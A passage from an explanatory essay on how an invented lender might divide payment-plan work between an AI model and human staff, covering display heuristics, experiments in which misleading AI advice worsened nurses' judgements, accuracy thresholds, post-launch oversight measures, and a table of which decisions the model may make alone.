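| Making sense of them | Match the display to the world's complexity and uncertainty | Irregular income appears as a range |
| | Put data in context | A missed payment appears beside the customer's earlier record |
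| Adapting | Interrupt no more forcefully than necessary | The model highlights a sentence before it recommends anything |
| | Let people take full control | The worker can stop the chat and discard the draft |
| | Let people vary how much they do themselves | She has time to conduct some interviews herself |
| Shifting perspective | Show the big picture and the details together | The budget appears beside the answers behind it |
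| | Make it easy to move between views | One click leads from a figure to the customer's message |
| Coordinating | Explain how the system generally works | The worker knows that the model cannot see debts to other lenders |
| | Explain the present decision | She sees which rules count against this customer |
| | Show the system's mode and what will change it | She can tell whether the model is replying, drafting or waiting |
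| | Make its behaviour predictable | She can see which question comes next |
| | Reveal when it has misread the world | The customer's words appear beside the model's interpretation |

The researchers drew an initial set of requirements from 120 articles. They revised the resulting heuristics after eight practitioners used them to evaluate five designs, and again after thirteen others scored two technologies each and commented on the wording. This process probably made the heuristics clearer, but it did not test whether teams perform better with displays that follow them. Jalaeian and colleagues say this still needs to be tested.

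The heuristics apply to displays, so they do not determine who should decide on a refusal, and they offer little guidance on what the customer sees. They can also conflict, since any added context takes time to read. The researchers write that users are always responsible for the outcome, even when the automation is in control, and infer that users must be able to take over. The inference is sound, but a lender that held workers responsible without giving them the time and power to take over would expose them to blame for outcomes they could not control.

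### Testing with a model that is wrong

Good results on the heuristics do not make a system ready for use, as Rayo himself said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). An experiment he had just published with Morey and David Woods in *npj Digital Medicine* shows why. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they were more concerned about the patients who turned out to need emergency care.

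All participants saw a display of the patient's vital signs and test results. They worked under four conditions: no AI help, the AI's percentage estimate of the risk of an emergency, AI notes marking the relevant data, and both the estimate and the notes.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53–67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% on this measure would mean that participants no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases, and a larger fall would mean that they worried more about the other cases than about the emergencies. Adding the notes to the estimate made no significant difference.

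When nurses saw a misleading AI estimate, they got cases wrong that they found easy on their own. Separate tests of the nurses and the AI would have missed this. The two would have seemed to complement each other, because nurses working alone found some of the cases the AI struggled with easy.

Most participants were students, and 12 nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would perform. The participants also saw a percentage on a monitoring screen, so the results may not apply to a paragraph in a chat. Still, another trial had a similar result. Misleading AI explanations made junior medical students significantly less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant benefit, according to a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026, *Study*).

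A simple calculation shows what the lender would miss by testing only with a good model. Assume that its workers make the right decision in 85% of cases alone, 95% when the model is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the model is right in a share $a$ of cases, it improves their decisions only when

$$0.95a + 0.40(1-a) > 0.85, \quad \text{which means} \quad a > \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

With a model that is right 95% of the time, the workers get 92% of cases right, but for customers whose cases the model gets wrong, the chance of a correct decision falls from 85% to 40%. If the model's accuracy drops to 75%, the workers get 81% right and would do better without it. A lender that tests only cases the model gets right never measures the 40%, so it cannot calculate the accuracy below which the model does harm.

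The threshold will differ between new recruits and experienced workers, and between easy and hard requests. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation study, reaches a similar conclusion about nurses. In that study, the accuracy an AI system needs depends on who uses it and for what, so a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient.

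The lender can run its test on past requests whose right answers a panel of experienced workers has agreed on. The test should include cases the model handled well, partly well and badly, and the lender should report the results for each kind separately. Workers should be assigned at random to see the model's advice or not. Correcting the model's mistakes on the test cases is worthwhile, but Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that every test misses some weaknesses and that a correction can introduce others. They recommend also testing whether people can recognise a failure and recover from it.

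### What to measure after launch

Managers will probably see the override rate first, which is the share of the model's proposals that workers change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, suggests comparing it with the model's measured error rate, since someone who never overrides a system that makes mistakes is not reviewing it. But the two rates can match even when workers override the wrong proposals. If the model wrongly refuses five customers in every hundred, one worker may reverse those five refusals while another reverses five correct ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing some cases where the reviewer agreed with the model.

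The overall rate at which people change a model's proposals can also hide refusals that nobody reviewed carefully. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers using recruitment software generally believed their managers were making the decisions. But the ICO often found signs that managers considered the high scorers and were unlikely to read the answers of people with low scores. If managers changed 20% of proposals to advance someone and none of an equal number of proposals to reject someone, the combined rate would be 10%, which could look healthy. The lender should therefore calculate a separate rate for refusals.

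Time per review is useful only when compared with how long a careful review takes. A median of nine minutes may look fine even if a quarter of the reviews take less than one minute. A short review is not always careless, because an experienced worker can settle an obvious case quickly, and a long review may include a break. The lender can use review times to choose which decisions a colleague should repeat, without treating them as a score.

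Planted errors test attention more directly. The ICO's *Human review* suggests mystery shopping exercises in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. At the lender, a supervisor could add an invented customer to the queue with a proposed refusal that is wrong. If the planted errors are cruder than real ones, reviewers will look better than they are, and they may learn to recognise the test cases. A small number of planted errors also gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has a measured rate of 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

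The best errors to plant are copies of real ones that reviewers missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether a defect was found during review, after review but before use, or once the work was in use. The lender could record this for wrong decisions on plans, which would give it realistic test cases and a check on the override rate.

To measure workers' skill, the lender has to have them work without the model for a while. Kevin Crowston, who studies how programmers learn with AI, told Scientific American that people can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing their own. The eight daily practice requests would show whether workers had become worse at ordinary cases, but not whether they had lost the ability to judge rare or complicated ones. The sample therefore needs some hard requests too, and the lender needs scores from before the launch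 for comparison. People may also take more care when they know someone is measuring them.

Counting resolved cases is the least reliable of these measures, because the count includes customers who gave up. Suppose the model closes 800 of 1,000 chats without a worker. The lender phones a random 100 of those 800 customers and learns that 15 still have the problem. The model therefore resolved about 68% of the chats, not 80%. Even that may be too high, since people who have given up on the lender may not answer its calls. A low number of complaints can also hide unresolved problems. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that customers may not know how to object, or may fear that objecting will count against them.

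### When to reopen the division

The lender should set its triggers before launch, because a manager who has already saved the wages will have a reason to explain away a bad result.

A new model is the clearest reason to recheck the division of work, even if its accuracy has barely changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand cases. A clearly better model is also a reason to retest the workers, who may check it less carefully, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did.

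The mix of customers can change while the model stays the same. If a large employer moves its staff to irregular shifts, the lender may receive many more requests from people whose income is hard to estimate. A model that was right in 95% of cases might then be right in only 75%, below the 82% it must exceed to help.

A decline in workers' skill is harder to recognise because it makes the model look more useful. If the workers' unaided accuracy drops from 85% to 75% and nothing else changes, the model needs to be right in only 64% of cases to beat them. A lender that compared the model with its current workers would conclude that the arrangement had become safer. The lender should compare the workers with their scores at launch and, if they have declined, give them more practice before it considers giving the model more work.

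Another warning sign, according to the ICO's draft guidance, is that reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them. The lender should also recheck the division of work after a change in the law, its own policy or the number of workers.

Some changes to the division of work cannot wait for a meeting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system in which the person handling an application may ignore the AI's assessment, while those who monitor the whole system may switch it off. The lender needs the same two powers, and enough staff to take over the model's work if it is switched off. The 80 simple plan requests the model handles each day would add 400 minutes of work, which is more than a single worker can do in a day.

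In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose adjusting the division of work continually as each party's capability, predictability and integrity change. They illustrate the idea with simulated agents in a maze. The lender could automatically move approvals to the workers as soon as the model's accuracy drops, but moving a function from workers to the model should require a manager's decision and a new test.

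### One defensible division

The table gives one defensible answer for the invented lender in late 2026.

| Function | May the model act alone? | Who decides | What that person must see | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Yes, if the answers match the records | Model; a worker if the check fails | The failed answers and an independent way to contact the borrower | Software can check a match, but a genuine borrower may fail |
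| Find out circumstances | Yes, for asking questions | Worker, if the answers are unclear or a refusal is possible | The customer's own words and what nobody has asked | The model asks good questions but may miss hesitation |
| Explain the account and options | Yes, when the records and policy are clear | Model; a worker for unclear cases | The question and the relevant parts of the policy | The lender can check most answers, but models still struggle with large policies |
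| Notice distress | Only to raise an alert | Worker | The live conversation and the words that prompted the alert | Both miss distress, and together they may miss less |
| Recommend an option | No, for now | Worker | A checked budget, several affordable plans and the customer's preferences | Expert people probably still do this better |
| Approve or refuse a payment plan | Approve: yes, if software confirms that she can afford it. Refuse: no | Model for approvals; for refusals, a worker who can make exceptions | The full chat, the account, every permitted plan and a way to question the customer | A refused customer is owed a hearing |
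| Change the account | Yes, once someone with authority has approved the change | Model, with a software check; a worker if the records disagree | The request and the record before and after | Mistakes are easy to detect and usually reversible |
| Handle a complaint | It may record the complaint and gather evidence, but not rule | A worker who took no part in the original decision | The complaint, the original conversation and the reasons for the decision | The system that made an error should not judge it |

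The entry for recommendations is the easiest to change because it rests mainly on customer ratings from one bank. If a trial found that customers kept up with the model's plans as often as with the workers' plans, that would be a good reason to drop the restriction. A reader might also want a worker to approve any plan for a customer who has just lost income, because the plan she asks for may be affordable but not the best one available. A lender with a serious fraud problem could reasonably have people verify identity before large changes.

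Some complaints may not need a worker. If the model has clearly charged a customer a late fee twice, it could refund the money immediately, since that gives her everything she asked for. A person would then handle only rejected or disputed complaints.

Accuracy tests can't settle the entry on refusals, because it depends on an argument about what the lender owes its customers. A reader who accepts Huq's case for well-tested machine decisions might let the model issue refusals and give customers a quick appeal to a worker. That would save most of the time the lender spends on refusals, but it would protect only the customers who appeal.
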